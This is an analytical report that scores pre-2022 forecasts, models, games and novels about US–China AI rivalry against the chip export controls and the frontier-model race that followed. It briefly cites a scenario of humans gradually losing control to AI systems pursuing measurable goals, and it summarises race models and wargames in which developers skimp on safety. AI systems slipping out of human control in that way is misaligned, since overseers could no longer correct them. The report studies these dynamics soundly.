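# US–China Rivalry in AI Scenarios Written Before 2022, Compared with the Chip Controls and the Race That Followed

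## The older scenarios and how to score them

Before 2022, many books, forecasts, games and official reports about the future of artificial intelligence featured the United States and China. They often put the two countries in an arms race, in which each builds up its military capability in response to the other, and often had China about to take the lead. A common event was the "Sputnik moment", named after the Soviet satellite of 1957, in which one country shows off a capability that alarms its rival and the rival's government mobilises. Most of these works are scenarios, meaning stories or structured descriptions of how the future could go, with or without dates and probabilities.

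Enough has happened since these scenarios were written to check them. In October 2022 the US government began to require licences for selling advanced AI chips to China, and it has revised those export controls repeatedly. American companies have stayed ahead in frontier models (the most capable general AI models at a given date), but by months rather than years. Judged against that record, some of the old premises look right and others look wrong. It is easier to show that a premise was wrong than to show that its author never had a reason for it and included it because stories of that kind always do.

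### Where the chips come from

A frontier model is a very large set of numbers that developers adjust by running computations on thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Running the finished model for users takes additional chips. People in the field call this computing power "compute". Anthropic, an American company that builds frontier models, calls access to chips the most important ingredient for developing AI. It has an interest in saying so, because it wants the US government to keep those chips from its Chinese competitors.

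No country makes such a chip alone. The largest designers, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, are American. They send their plans to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other firms. For the best chips, the foundry is nearly always TSMC in Taiwan, which the research group Epoch AI estimates has about 90% of the world's most advanced fabrication. The foundry prints the circuits onto silicon wafers with lithography machines. Only the Dutch company ASML builds the extreme ultraviolet machines needed for the finest patterns.

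The logic die, which comes off the wafer, does the arithmetic. It would sit idle without a fast supply of data, so each die needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it. These come from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. TSMC then mounts the dies and memory together on a thin layer of silicon wiring, a step called advanced packaging. Epoch estimates that a foundry makes the logic die about sixteen weeks before the chip ships, and that packaging happens about eight weeks before shipping.

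A shortage at any one of these steps holds up the whole chip, and the bottleneck shifts over time. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), it was packaging in late 2024 and early 2025, and then memory, which Epoch expects to stay short through 2027. By the end of 2025, memory made up about two-thirds of an AI chip's component costs. The four American designers used more than 90% of the world's HBM in 2025 and between 80% and more than 90% of the packaging, depending on which Epoch estimate one uses. They used only about 12% of the advanced logic wafers, because phones, computers and networking equipment need them too. Epoch estimates these figures from company revenues, prices and assumed factory yields, so they show rough proportions rather than precise values.

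A government can therefore slow another country's AI industry without making any chips itself, provided it has leverage over one of the firms in the supply chain. Buyers can anticipate this. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, about 38% of the HBM supply in the last quarter of 2024 went to none of the four designers, which fits reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling ahead of new American controls. A scenario that includes only the United States and China leaves out Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, which together account for most of the production chain.

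### The works

The works below run from 2013 to 2021. They are of different kinds, and the kind matters for the scoring.

- **2013, formal model.** Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, assume that rival teams will skimp on safety to finish first; the teams have no nationality.
- **2018, forecast.** Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who once ran Google's business in China, assumes in *AI Superpowers* that there are two powers that count and that China is drawing level.
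- **2019, warning.** Webb, in *The Big Nine*, assumes that six American and three Chinese companies will shape AI for everybody else.
- **2020, game.** Role-play exercises such as *Intelligence Rising* assume that governments and companies compete for advanced AI and may or may not cooperate.
- **March 2021, official report and warning.** The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence assumes that China could overtake the United States within a decade if nothing changes.
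- **March 2021, novel.** War stories such as *2034*, by Elliot Ackerman and James Stavridis, assume that China has gained a technological edge in secret and will use it.
- **August 2021, forecast in story form.** Kokotajlo (2021), in *What 2026 looks like*, assumes that the two countries will fight over chips.

The list includes only works that bear on rivalry between states, mostly ones with China in them, so it cannot show how common the US–China race was in writing about AI generally. Several of the best-known stories of the period did not include it. Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), which AI safety researchers still cite constantly, describes humans gradually losing control to systems that pursue measurable goals. It includes competitive pressure, since some "states" try to put the brakes on and fall behind economically and militarily, but it names no country. Max Tegmark's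 story of the "Omega Team", which opens his book *Life 3.0* and which Nautilus printed as *The Last Invention of Man* (2017), is about a company that builds a superhuman AI in secret. According to New Left Review's summary, the story ends with a world state run by that company. The oldest item on the list, the 2013 model, refers to trust "between nations and groups" without naming the nations.

Well-known scenarios are also a biased sample. People reread Kokotajlo's scenario because so much of it came true, and nobody keeps track of the scenarios from 2021 that went wrong in the first year. A high score for a work that became well known for being right is weak evidence of how well such scenarios do in general.

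### Scoring a scenario

A prediction inside a scenario usually has four parts: the claim, the date, the mechanism that is supposed to cause the event, and the conditions under which the author expects it. A prediction can be right about some of these and wrong about others, so each part needs its own score.

*What 2026 looks like* offers an example that doesn't involve geopolitics. It predicts that in 2025 AI systems will play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, as well as human experts. The mechanism is a large pre-trained model built into a bigger system, which engineers then train as a whole by reinforcement learning, using large numbers of human opponents as a check. The prediction is conditional on the earlier parts of the scenario, because Kokotajlo wrote each year on the assumption that the year before had gone as described. Meta's program Cicero reached about that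 level in November 2022, with a fairly small language model coupled to a separate planning component. The claim was therefore right, but the predicted date was about three years too late, and the mechanism was right in outline but wrong about the model's size. Scott Alexander's *Introducing AI 2027* (2025) lists the Diplomacy prediction among Kokotajlo's errors, which is a fair judgment of the date but too harsh on the rest of the prediction.

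Dates are hard to score because stories often give them loosely. The later scenario *AI 2027* describes a series of fictional AI models, and on the blog of the AI Futures Project, the group that produced it, a reader asked when two of them were meant to come out. The headings on the scenario's website pointed to December, but a graph in circulation seemed to put them in the middle of the year. In the same discussion, one of the scenario's writers objected that a grader had read an event set in early 2027 as a prediction for the end of 2025. This confusion arose even though the writers were available to answer questions, so a phrase like "within a decade" in a 2018 book needs careful reading. The rule here is to use the date the text gives, or the latest one it reasonably allows, and to mark a missed date separately from a false claim.

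Warnings need to be scored differently. Webb's page for her book describes its last part as "intended to jolt us into action", so she was hoping to be wrong. A warning that something will happen unless we act covers only the case where we don't, so if people act and the disaster doesn't happen, the warning should be marked "untested". It should get that mark only if we can identify the action and it was large enough and early enough to have made the difference. Otherwise, any failed prediction could be excused as a successful warning. If nobody did what the author asked and the bad outcome still didn't happen, the warning was wrong.

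A scenario that predicts the right outcome for the wrong reason should get partial credit. Suppose an author wrote in 2018 that China would still trail in 2025 because its universities could not train enough researchers. If China does trail, but because it lacks chips, the author was right about the result and wrong about the cause. That error matters because readers would have acted on the cause. A government that believed the author would have watched enrolment figures and ignored memory factories.

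Some works have no outcome to check. A formal model describes a mechanism and gives no dates, so it can be scored on whether the conditions it assumes arose and whether people then behaved as it describes. The players decide how a game ends, so only its rules and starting positions can be scored. A novel needs a plot, so Ackerman and Stavridis shouldn't be marked down because no fleet sank. A novel can be scored on the state of the world that its author expects readers to accept without argument.

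One should also score each claim separately, never the story as a whole. If a scenario makes ten independent claims and each has an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 11%. Christiano makes this point about his own subject: "Any precise vision for catastrophe will necessarily be highly unlikely." A detailed scenario will be wrong somewhere even when its author has excellent judgment, so scoring whole stories would unfairly favor vague ones. The scoring should also reflect how hard each claim was to predict. By 2021 the tariff war between Washington and Beijing was three years old, so predicting that trade friction would continue took little foresight.

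Hindsight also makes authors look foolish for not knowing what nobody knew, and Kokotajlo tried to head this off. He admitted that he "had to make a bunch of stuff up" to reach the level of detail he wanted, said he expected the real world to diverge quickly, and invited later critics of his judgment to produce a scenario of their own, written in 2021, that was as detailed and more accurate. That seems a reasonable defence of his judgment, but whether his claims were true doesn't depend on what anyone else wrote.

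Hindsight also makes scenarios look more accurate, because a reader who knows what happened can mistake loose phrases for descriptions of it. Alexander wrote that Kokotajlo "got it all right" and then gave the exceptions, among them that the chip controls came in late 2022, not 2024. Alexander is a careful writer, but he was also helping Kokotajlo with the sequel he was introducing, *AI 2027*, so he was judging a colleague's work. Scorers can reduce this bias by settling what a sentence meant from its own text and date before looking at the outcome. They can't remove it, because nobody scoring these works now can forget the controls of October 2022.

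### When a premise is only a convention

*What 2026 looks like* notes that "Most stories are written backwards," which explains a good deal about this literature. The author knows the ending and arranges events to reach it. Kokotajlo tried to avoid this by writing forwards a year at a time and by first putting drafts through a workshop. His announcement of the *Vignettes workshop* (June 2021) asked participants to attack the implausible parts of each other's future histories, with objections such as "Wouldn't the US government do something at that point?" Most authors had no such check. An author whose story ends in a catastrophe caused by haste needs a rival to explain the haste, and China is the obvious candidate whether or not anyone has looked into what China is doing.

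A premise of that sort is a genre convention, meaning that stories of one kind repeat it because the plot or argument needs it, without giving evidence for it. This report identifies such conventions using three criteria of its own, which don't come from a published method.

1. Did the author give evidence for it? If not, the premise fails.
2. Did authors with different evidence repeat it? Agreement among people whose separate findings each support a premise is corroboration, and the premise passes. It fails if authors knew quite different things, or nothing much, and the same premise came out every time.
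3. Did it survive contrary evidence unchanged? If so, it fails.

The canals of Mars make a good trial run because nobody now has a stake in them. In 1877 the astronomer Giovanni Schiaparelli drew straight lines on his maps of the planet, and in the 1890s Percival Lowell argued from his own observations that Martians had dug them. In 1909 Eugène Antoniadi looked through a much better telescope near Paris and saw the lines break up into irregular patches. Edgar Rice Burroughs still put canals on Mars in 1912, as did Robert Heinlein in 1949 and Ray Bradbury in 1950. The novelists offered no evidence, and they described the same waterways despite knowing very different amounts of astronomy (Heinlein was a trained engineer, Burroughs was not). The canals also stayed in fiction through four decades of contrary observation. The fictional canals therefore fail on all three counts and were a convention.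 Lowell passes the first question because he had evidence, though it was bad, and fails the third because he held to his canals until he died. His claim was a mistaken hypothesis that he stubbornly kept, rather than a convention.

A premise counts as a convention only if it fails all three questions. A premise about China can be a convention and still be accurate, just as the novelists would have been right by luck if a spacecraft had found canals.

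The test has three weaknesses. Novelists are not expected to cite evidence, so its absence means less in a novel than in a government report. The third question can be answered only from work written after the contrary evidence came in. Most of these authors published only once on the subject, so the premise has to be traced across works by different authors. The second question is harder to answer when the people repeating a premise stand to gain from it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how technology companies promoted the idea of a race with China in advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings, in support of policies that ranged from export controls to lighter regulation. A company with a motive may still be right, but its repetition of the premise should not count as independent evidence.

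## Kai-Fu Lee's forecast that China would lead by 2023

In September 2018 Kai-Fu Lee told a conference in San Francisco that America was ahead in AI and that China would take the lead in five years. This is probably the best-known forecast that China would win. The Register reported the speech in *China will overtake America as leading AI superpower, warns ex-Google Beijing bigwig*, and Lee's book *AI Superpowers*, published the same month, made the case at length. The book became a best-seller, and US senators eagerly read advance copies, according to a 2025 profile of Lee in The Wire China.

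The five years ended in September 2023, and China was not ahead. OpenAI had released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and the stronger model GPT-4 in March 2023, and Chinese companies were trying to catch up. Private investors put almost nine times as much money into AI in the United States as in China in 2023, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) by SCSP, a Washington think tank. SCSP also credits a handful of large American companies with most of the foundation models (general models that developers adapt to many tasks) of the preceding five years. Lee's reasons for predicting a Chinese lead were of mixed quality, and his more detailed predictions were more accurate than the headline claim.

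### How Lee argued

Lee thought the important discovery had already happened. Deep learning, the method of training many-layered networks on large amounts of data, had started to work about a decade earlier. Lee calls it the field's only true breakthrough in sixty years in his essay *The Four Waves of A.I.* (2018), adapted from the book. He thought the remaining task was to apply it everywhere, as people had once done with electricity, so the race was over who could "implement faster and better", as he told the forum covered in Barrett's *Ex-Google Exec Kai-Fu Lee Says China Is Winning the Race* (2018). In a talk that Stanford Engineering's *Who is winning the artificial intelligence race?* summarises, he said America would find it hard to keep its lead without big breakthroughs, because the technology was by then reasonably well understood.

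If that was right, a country could do without the very best scientists. Lee said at Stanford that "young AI engineers will suffice" for most applications, and China had many of them. The quality of a product would depend mainly on how much data was available to train it. Lee thought China had a large advantage in data because its 1.4 billion people did much of their shopping and paying by phone, which left a record each time. In the book he called data the new oil and China the new Saudi Arabia.

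He also thought Chinese entrepreneurs were tougher. They worked from nine in the morning to nine at night, six or seven days a week, in a market where companies copied each other. He believed this had produced apps, such as WeChat, that were better than their American counterparts. He expected the Chinese state to help with money and light regulation, and in 2017 it had announced a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030.

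Investors seemed to agree with Lee. He said that in one recent year, 48% of the venture capital going into AI went to China and 38% to the United States, which matches the data firm CB Insights' figures for 2017. That year was unusual, as China's share had been only 11.3% in 2016. By 2023, the United States was receiving far more than China, on a somewhat different measure.

Lee gave evidence for his forecast, so it was not a genre convention. He also had a stake in it, because his firm, Sinovation Ventures, had invested in Megvii, a Chinese face-recognition company that he cited in the speech as one of China's successes. Although later writers often cite him on the AI arms race, he was describing commercial competition. He told the San Francisco audience that he wanted to avoid Cold War metaphors, and that AI was more like electricity than a nuclear weapon.

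### Four kinds of AI

The book divides AI into four "waves" and estimates how capability in each was split between the two countries in 2018 and how it would be split five years later. The numbers are Lee's own judgments and don't use a defined unit of measurement. Readers can check which country was ahead and which way the balance moved, but hardly whether the right figure was 60 or 65.

| Kind of AI | China–US, 2018 | China–US, forecast for 2023 | Score |
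|---|---|---|---|
| Internet AI: recommending videos, posts and goods | 50–50 | 60–40 | Plausible, no measure settles it |
| Business AI: finding patterns in company records, such as loans | 10–90 | 30–70 | Right about who would lead |
| Perception AI: recognising faces, speech and objects | 60–40 | 80–20 | Right for use, unclear for technical quality |
| Autonomous AI: driverless cars, drones and robots | 10–90 | 50–50 | Roughly right |

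Lee expected China's data to give it the edge in internet AI (Brown, 2021, *The Four Waves Of AI*). TikTok, which belongs to the Chinese company ByteDance, did become the world's most downloaded app because its software is so good at choosing the next video, and Western companies then copied the short-video format. But at the TED AI conference in 2025, Lee was still predicting that Chinese giants would outpace Meta and YouTube in consumer AI, VentureBeat reported. It would be generous to say that China had a clear lead by 2023.

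Lee expected the United States to stay well ahead in business AI, and it did. In 2025 he explained that Chinese companies have never got used to paying for software by subscription. Nobody can say whether China tripled its share from 10 to 30 percent, as he forecast.

The evidence on perception is better. Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, collected much of it in the Belfer Center's *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?* (2020). Chinese teams took the top five places in an international face-recognition contest in 2018, and Chinese firms sold a third of the world's security cameras. But Allison and Schmidt thought the United States had "essentially conceded the race" because Americans worried about privacy. If so, China's lead in using perception technology is weak evidence about which country could build the better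 system.

Lee's boldest forecast was in autonomous AI, where he expected China to go from far behind the US to level with it. By late 2023, companies in both countries were carrying passengers in driverless taxis. China already dominated small drones, with the Shenzhen company DJI holding about 70% of the world market, according to Allison and Schmidt. In 2025 Lee said that Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer, was the furthest ahead in building affordable humanoid robots, though he still expected America to have the best research ideas. Lee has a stake in the matter, but American investors' reluctance to fund robots, which he also pointed out, supports his view. In 2018 he had expected government effort to close the gap, but in 2025 he gave more weight to cheap manufacturing and supply chains, so his forecast was right about the result but only partly right about the cause.

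An equal-weight average of the four rows, which Lee did not calculate, gives China about a third of the total in 2018 and 55% in 2023. This fits his headline forecast that China would narrowly lead. The four rows mostly held up, but the headline forecast failed because the table omitted general-purpose language models, the systems that can write, answer questions and program, which came to matter more than anything in it.

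### Data, text and chips

Lee's premise about data suited the AI of 2018. Neural networks then usually learned from examples labelled with the right answer. Internet companies got these labels for free because, as Lee explained in his essay, users label data automatically as they browse, by buying or not buying something. A company with more customers has more examples, and its rivals can't copy them. This is a real advantage in building programs that recommend videos or spot bad loans.

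A language model learns mostly by predicting the next word in a piece of text. The text itself contains the right answer, so nobody has to label it. Developers collected most of the text from the public web, much of which is in English. A billion records of phone payments would teach a model almost nothing about how to write an essay or a computer program. The comparison with oil failed because an oilfield belongs to one country, while laboratories in either country could download the same web pages.

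Because the text was available to everybody, computing power became a much tighter limit. By a common rule of thumb, training such a model takes six arithmetic operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) it is trained on. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, so it needed roughly 3 × 10²³ operations. A chip that sustained 100 trillion operations a second would take a hundred years to do that many. A developer would need about 1,200 of these chips to finish in a month, and later models took far more computing.

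Lee's premise that the age of discovery was over proved wrong, as did his premise about data. Google researchers had published the transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models, in June 2017, more than a year before Lee's book came out. American laboratories then found that transformers kept improving as they grew. Lee had said that a period without breakthroughs would favour China. By the same reasoning, a period with them should favour America, and that part of his argument holds up well.

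Lee paid little attention to chips. He wrote in his essay that AI algorithms need "vast computational power" as well as data, but he explained China's rise by its market, data and entrepreneurs and did not discuss who would supply the computing. The book, as quoted in the study guide SuperSummary, lists data, entrepreneurs, scientists and government policy as the four building blocks of an AI superpower. In his San Francisco speech he named a Chinese chip company, Bitmain, among the country's billion-dollar start-ups, but it specialised in chips for mining cryptocurrency. In 2023 Lee founded a language-model company in Beijing, 01.AI. American export controls cut it off from the leading chips, and he has described making do with Chinese ones as "not fun".

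### Jeffrey Ding's index

Six months before Lee's speech, Jeffrey Ding, a researcher at Oxford, had looked at much the same evidence and singled out chips. His *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018) treats the idea that China was winning an AI arms race as a myth. To test that idea, Ding named four drivers of AI development, estimated each country's share of the world total for each one, and averaged the four shares.

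| Driver | How Ding measured it | China | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Share of chip production; funding for makers of one type of AI chip | 5.8 | 46.2 |
| Data | Mobile phone users | 20.0 | 5.5 |
| Research | AI experts; papers presented at a leading conference | 16.8 | 37.3 |
| Companies | Number of AI firms; investment in them | 25.9 | 41.1 |
| Average | | 17 | 33 |

By this count, China had about half of America's capability, or a third of the two countries' combined total. Lee's four rows for 2018 average almost exactly the same share. Although the two men agreed on where the countries stood, they disagreed about which driver would matter next.

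Ding's index allows a rough test of that disagreement. Baidu's chief operating officer at the time, Qi Lu, had argued, much like Lee, that data would outweigh everything else. Ding worked out how heavily one would have to weight data for China to draw level and got a figure of more than four times the weight of each other driver. It is easy to check. If *w* is the weight on data and every other driver counts once, the countries are level when

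20*w* + 48.5 = 5.5*w* + 124.6

which gives *w* ≈ 5.2. Someone could have believed that in 2018, but it was a strong claim, and most people who repeated the line about oil probably didn't realise how strong. Giving hardware double weight, which in hindsight looks closer to the truth, moves the scores to about 15 for China and 35 for the United States.

Ding's discussion of hardware has held up better than anything else in this part of the literature. China depended heavily on foreign companies for GPUs, the graphics chips that were best for training AI. Four of the ten largest American chip-makers specialised in them, compared with none of the ten largest Chinese ones. Chinese factories met less than 13% of the country's demand for integrated circuits, despite years of subsidies, foreign acquisitions and theft of designs. Ding concluded that catching up in AI hardware might take a long time,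 "if it happens at all".

He called the index a first cut, and it is crude. It measures data by counting phone users, which covers the kind of data Lee had in mind but not web text. It also describes a single point in time, so it can't be scored as a forecast. But it does show that a reader in 2018 could have known about China's dependence on foreign chips.

Ding later disputed another part of Lee's argument, the assumption that China would be better at putting AI to use even if America was better at inventing it. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, Ding argues that China is weak at spreading new technology through ordinary businesses, citing its slow adoption of earlier information technology and its shortage of skilled workers. Ding (2023) made a similar case to the US Senate's intelligence committee, calling the problem a "diffusion deficit". The evidence since then is mixed. MERICS, a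 German research institute that studies China, finds that Chinese adoption of language models is high and that hardware limits wider use. But Lee's 2025 remarks about Chinese firms and software subscriptions are closer to Ding's view than to his own earlier one.

The Center for Data Innovation, an American think tank, also disagreed with the forecast before 2023. Its 2019 comparison ranked the United States first, China second and the European Union third. Its January 2021 update gave the same ranking and, in Tech Wire Asia's summary, showed a substantial American lead that China was quickly closing. This judgment was more modest and more accurate than Lee's, but it got much less attention than the warnings published around the same time.

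### Allison and Chaillan

The first prominent warning after Lee's book was *Is China Beating America to AI Supremacy?* (Allison, 2019), which called China a "full-spectrum peer competitor" in commercial and military uses of AI. Allison's 2020 essay with Schmidt added that China was on course to overtake the United States within a decade unless America mobilised. *The Great Tech Rivalry* (Allison, Klyman and colleagues, 2021), a Harvard report, repeated the warning at greater length.

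These three confirmations of Lee are not independent, because they come from a small group of people who were largely quoting one another. Allison and Schmidt recommend *AI Superpowers*, repeat its comparison of China with Saudi Arabia, and mention that Lee had shown Allison around Beijing's technology district. The Harvard report lists Lee among its key sources on AI. It also attributes the verdict "full-spectrum peer competitor" to Schmidt, though the phrase had appeared under Allison's own name in 2019. Schmidt may well have coined it, since the two were working together, but he was also one of the report's reviewers and chaired the national commission that gave a similar warning in March 2021.

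Some of their numbers were also weak evidence. The Harvard report supports its claim that Chinese firms led in speech technology by comparing the 700 million users of iFlytek, a Chinese voice-recognition company, with the smaller number who talk to Apple's Siri. The source is a company press release, and the number of users doesn't show whose system is better. On hardware, Allison and Schmidt cited China's 219 of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, compared with America's 116. Ding had already warned that conventional supercomputers might matter little if other countries built machines designed for AI.

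In a rarely quoted passage, Allison and Schmidt wrote that China would have the advantage if the next decade was one of implementation, but that America would have it if the most significant advances came from breakthroughs like deep learning. They also expected the United States to keep its lead in advanced semiconductors for the decade. Both statements have held up so far, although they also claimed in the same essay that in AI "brain power matters more than computing power". By December 2021 Allison and his colleagues were more worried about chips and thought that China might soon catch up in designing and making them. China has not caught up at the leading edge, but the controls that Washington imposed ten months later cut off much of the equipment it would have needed, so under the rule for warnings this one is best marked untested. The prediction that China will overtake the United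 States has until about 2030 to come true.

Nicolas Chaillan, the first chief software officer of the US Air Force, gave the bleakest warning. After resigning in protest at how slowly the military was adopting new technology, he told the Financial Times in October 2021 that America had "no competing fighting chance against China in 15 to 20 years" and that the matter was already "a done deal" (DW, *US has lost AI race with China, ex-Pentagon chief says*, 2021). BusinessLIVE's *China heading for global dominance in key emerging technologies* (2021) reported Western intelligence assessments that China would dominate many emerging technologies within a decade or so.

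Chaillan had worked at the Pentagon, and his complaints about it may have been fair. He called the cyber defences of some government departments "kindergarten level", but that is a criticism of American bureaucracy and gives little evidence about whether Chinese laboratories were building better AI. Verdict pointed out that he was also listed as the founder of a cybersecurity company that sold to federal agencies. The Next Web's *Sorry former Pentagon expert, but China is nowhere near winning* (2021) rejected his claim within days. His long-range prediction extends to somewhere between 2036 and 2041, so it is still open. His claim that the race was already over was false, since the most important American advances in language models came after he made it.

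### What Lee said later

By 2019 Lee was predicting that in about five years, roughly half the world would use mostly American software and the other half mostly Chinese. He was right that the two industries would separate, and Sinovation had closed its American office in 2018. There is much less evidence that the world split evenly between them.

In July 2021, he returned to his forecast in a speech published as Caixin's *Five Ways AI Will Put China Ahead* (2021). He recalled predicting that China would "catch up" around 2023 "in terms of realizing industrial value". Both phrases make the forecast weaker than a prediction that China would lead in AI. He said his predictions were already coming true and gave the same kinds of reasons as before, though he now put talent first. He conceded that China had some "hard technology bottlenecks" to solve but didn't name them. He then made new predictions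 for the next twenty years, including Chinese leadership in automated manufacturing and fully driverless cars. Most of these can't be judged before 2041.

Others continued to make the forecast without a date, so it could no longer be proved wrong. A year after Lee's deadline, ITIF, another Washington think tank, wrote in *How Innovative Is China in AI?* (2024) that it was "only a matter of time" before China caught up with or surpassed the United States.

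Lee's forecasts became more specific. In January 2025 he predicted that Chinese companies would shine that year in AI apps. At the TED AI conference later in 2025 he no longer forecast a single winner. He put China ahead in robots and consumer applications, and America ahead in business adoption and the most advanced research. He also put China ahead in open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. His 2018 table had not included this field. He said the ten most highly rated open-weight models were all Chinese, although he expected most of the money to stay with closed models.

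## Arms-race models, games and novels, 2013–2021

While Lee wrote about commercial competition, other writers of the period asked where an arms race would lead. Three well-known attempts are a mathematical model, a role-playing game and a war novel.

### The precipice model

In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues modelled a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

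A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If enmity is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if it is 1, the team thinks a rival's working AI would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams and both know how capable each of them is. Call the gap in capability the lead, *L*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *L*. It would then win, and its expected payoff would be about *s* − *L*. If it lets the leader win instead, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*), which is the chance that the leader's AI works times what that is worth to the follower. Overtaking doesn't pay as long as

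*s* − *L* ≤ *s*(1 − *e*)

which simplifies to *s* ≤ *L*/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing, so it chooses *s* = *L*/*e*, or full safety if the lead is bigger than the enmity.

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.6, the leader's safety is 0.5. The follower gets 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 if it concedes. To win, it would have to cut its safety to 0.2, and winning would then also be worth 0.2, so it has nothing to gain. There is then a 50% chance of a disaster that neither team wants. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula and explain that the second team's gain from winning doesn't make up for the extra risk.

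If the teams take turns, both starting with full precautions, the follower first cuts its safety to just under 0.7 and moves in front. The leader cuts its own safety slightly to get back in front, and this continues until the leader is at 0.5 and the follower at 0.2. If the teams choose simultaneously, some lower levels of safety are also stable, down to a level equal to the lead (0.3 here). The formula therefore gives the safest of the stable outcomes.

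The model is also relevant to a common argument for holding China back, that a longer lead would let American companies be more careful. In the model, a longer lead increases safety if enmity stays the same. But if the measures that double the lead also double the enmity, safety doesn't change.

To find the overall risk, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is high, skill matters more than cutting corners. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2 and enmity is 1:

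| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger. When everyone's capability is public, for example, the top two of five teams are likely to be closer in capability than two teams competing alone. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, because then only weak teams take risks, and the winner from a large field is rarely weak.

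More surprisingly, teams are safest when they know nothing about capabilities, because a team that can see a rival close behind has a much stronger reason to skimp on safety. Companies that publish their models' test scores are closer to the table's bottom row, where everything is public, than to the top row, where nothing is known. With less enmity, making everything public can be safer than having each team know only its own capability. For two teams with an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 1, the risk is 42% if everything is public and 56% if each knows only its own capability.

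These results depend on the strong assumptions that the first AI settles the contest, that a disaster is equally bad for everyone, and that precautions always slow development. The last assumption would fail if customers abandoned a company whose AI misbehaved, since precautions might then help it win. The model also applies equally well to two companies in San Francisco and to the United States and China. It shows how a race could become dangerous, but it is not evidence that any two countries are in one.

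### Intelligence Rising

*Intelligence Rising* is a game in which people play the rivals. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) describes two years of development and more than 30 events, the early ones with almost no fixed rules. A more structured version has eight roles: the president and defence minister of China, the president and defence secretary of the United States, and the chief executives and AI laboratory heads of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Tencent, a Chinese internet company.

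Each turn, players negotiate and then choose their actions, some public and some secret. They divide a limited stock of AI "talent" among projects on a technology tree, where each advance unlocks others, and roll one die per unit of talent to see whether a project succeeds. A facilitator decides the outcome of anything else they try, such as spying, lobbying or signing a treaty. A "world chaos" score tracks how unstable the world has become.

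The designers moved the game online in 2020 and changed the rules. Four teams, representing two governments and two companies, now had scores for soft power, military power, cyber power and money, and could take two policy actions each turn. Each team had conditions for winning, but everyone could also lose. The technology tree ended in "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Any team that built it rolled dice to see whether it was safe.

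Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, look back on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Three facilitators listed what they had seen, and a fourth researcher, who had not run any of the games, helped them group their notes. They had filled in a record form for only 17 of the games and didn't count how often races arose. They describe the frequencies in words:

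| What happened | How often |
|---|---|
| Companies raced each other when research was public | Almost always |
| Governments raced through companies they supported | Most games |
| Governments raced each other directly | A large minority |
| The side that was behind attacked to stop the leader | Quite a few games |
| China invaded Taiwan, mainly for its chip factories | About a third of the most recent games |
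| Someone used nuclear weapons | A few games |
| A team with transformative AI delayed using it because of imminent safety concerns | Never |

The facilitators explicitly offered the option to delay in almost every game, and many players were already worried about AI safety before playing. Some players agreed to pause before reaching that level, and those games tended to go better. In the few games with an agreement to slow down or develop the AI jointly, at least one important party usually cheated.

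Avin and colleagues built much of the rivalry into the game themselves. They believed that role-play needs conflict to produce creative ideas, and they made talent scarce partly to create that tension. They set up the later version so that companies ran ahead of governments unless the governments acted early. They also made technical progress faster than they expected it to be in reality, though they later found that the faster pace had been more accurate.

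The structured game also assumed which countries would lead, since one of the questions behind it was how relations between "the two leading AI powers, US and China" would affect the technology. Ding's 2018 index supports that choice by giving the two countries the largest shares of AI capability, but it leaves half of the world's capability to everyone else. The facilitators had tried adding other teams in the early games and found that players without advanced AI, or direct authority over it, had little to do. As a result, nobody plays Taiwan's government, even though players fight over Taiwan.

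The early games, which had no fixed rules, touched on religion, the environment and international agreements as well as espionage and weapons, and Avin and colleagues found it difficult to see patterns in them. In one, three people played the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. It ended in 2035 with 17.1% unemployment, a population that was mostly content because of a universal basic income, and China preparing to build a small city on Mars. The stories seem to have become more alike as the rules became tighter, though one game is weak evidence for this.

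Although neither the rules nor anyone else told them to, players on the Chinese government and Chinese company teams often sat at one table and planned together. The rules also didn't require players to treat China as at least as careful about safety as the United States, but they tended to do so. Most players came from Europe or North America, though, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that many were less comfortable playing Chinese roles than Western ones. Their play is therefore decent evidence of what well-informed Westerners expected from Beijing, but poor evidence of what Beijing would do.

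The attacks by the losing side made the strongest impression on the facilitators, who became much more worried about war. Players who were behind felt that a rival with transformative AI would threaten their country's existence, so attacking seemed justified. The facilitators came to think that a good outcome often required a prior agreement to let each side keep its own form of government. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) reaches a similar view by argument. The United States might want to race if superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and if states put survival first. The paper argues that these same assumptions make a race extremely dangerous, partly because it raises the risk of great-power war. The two works support each other less than they might seem to, because both assume that the winner gains overwhelming power.

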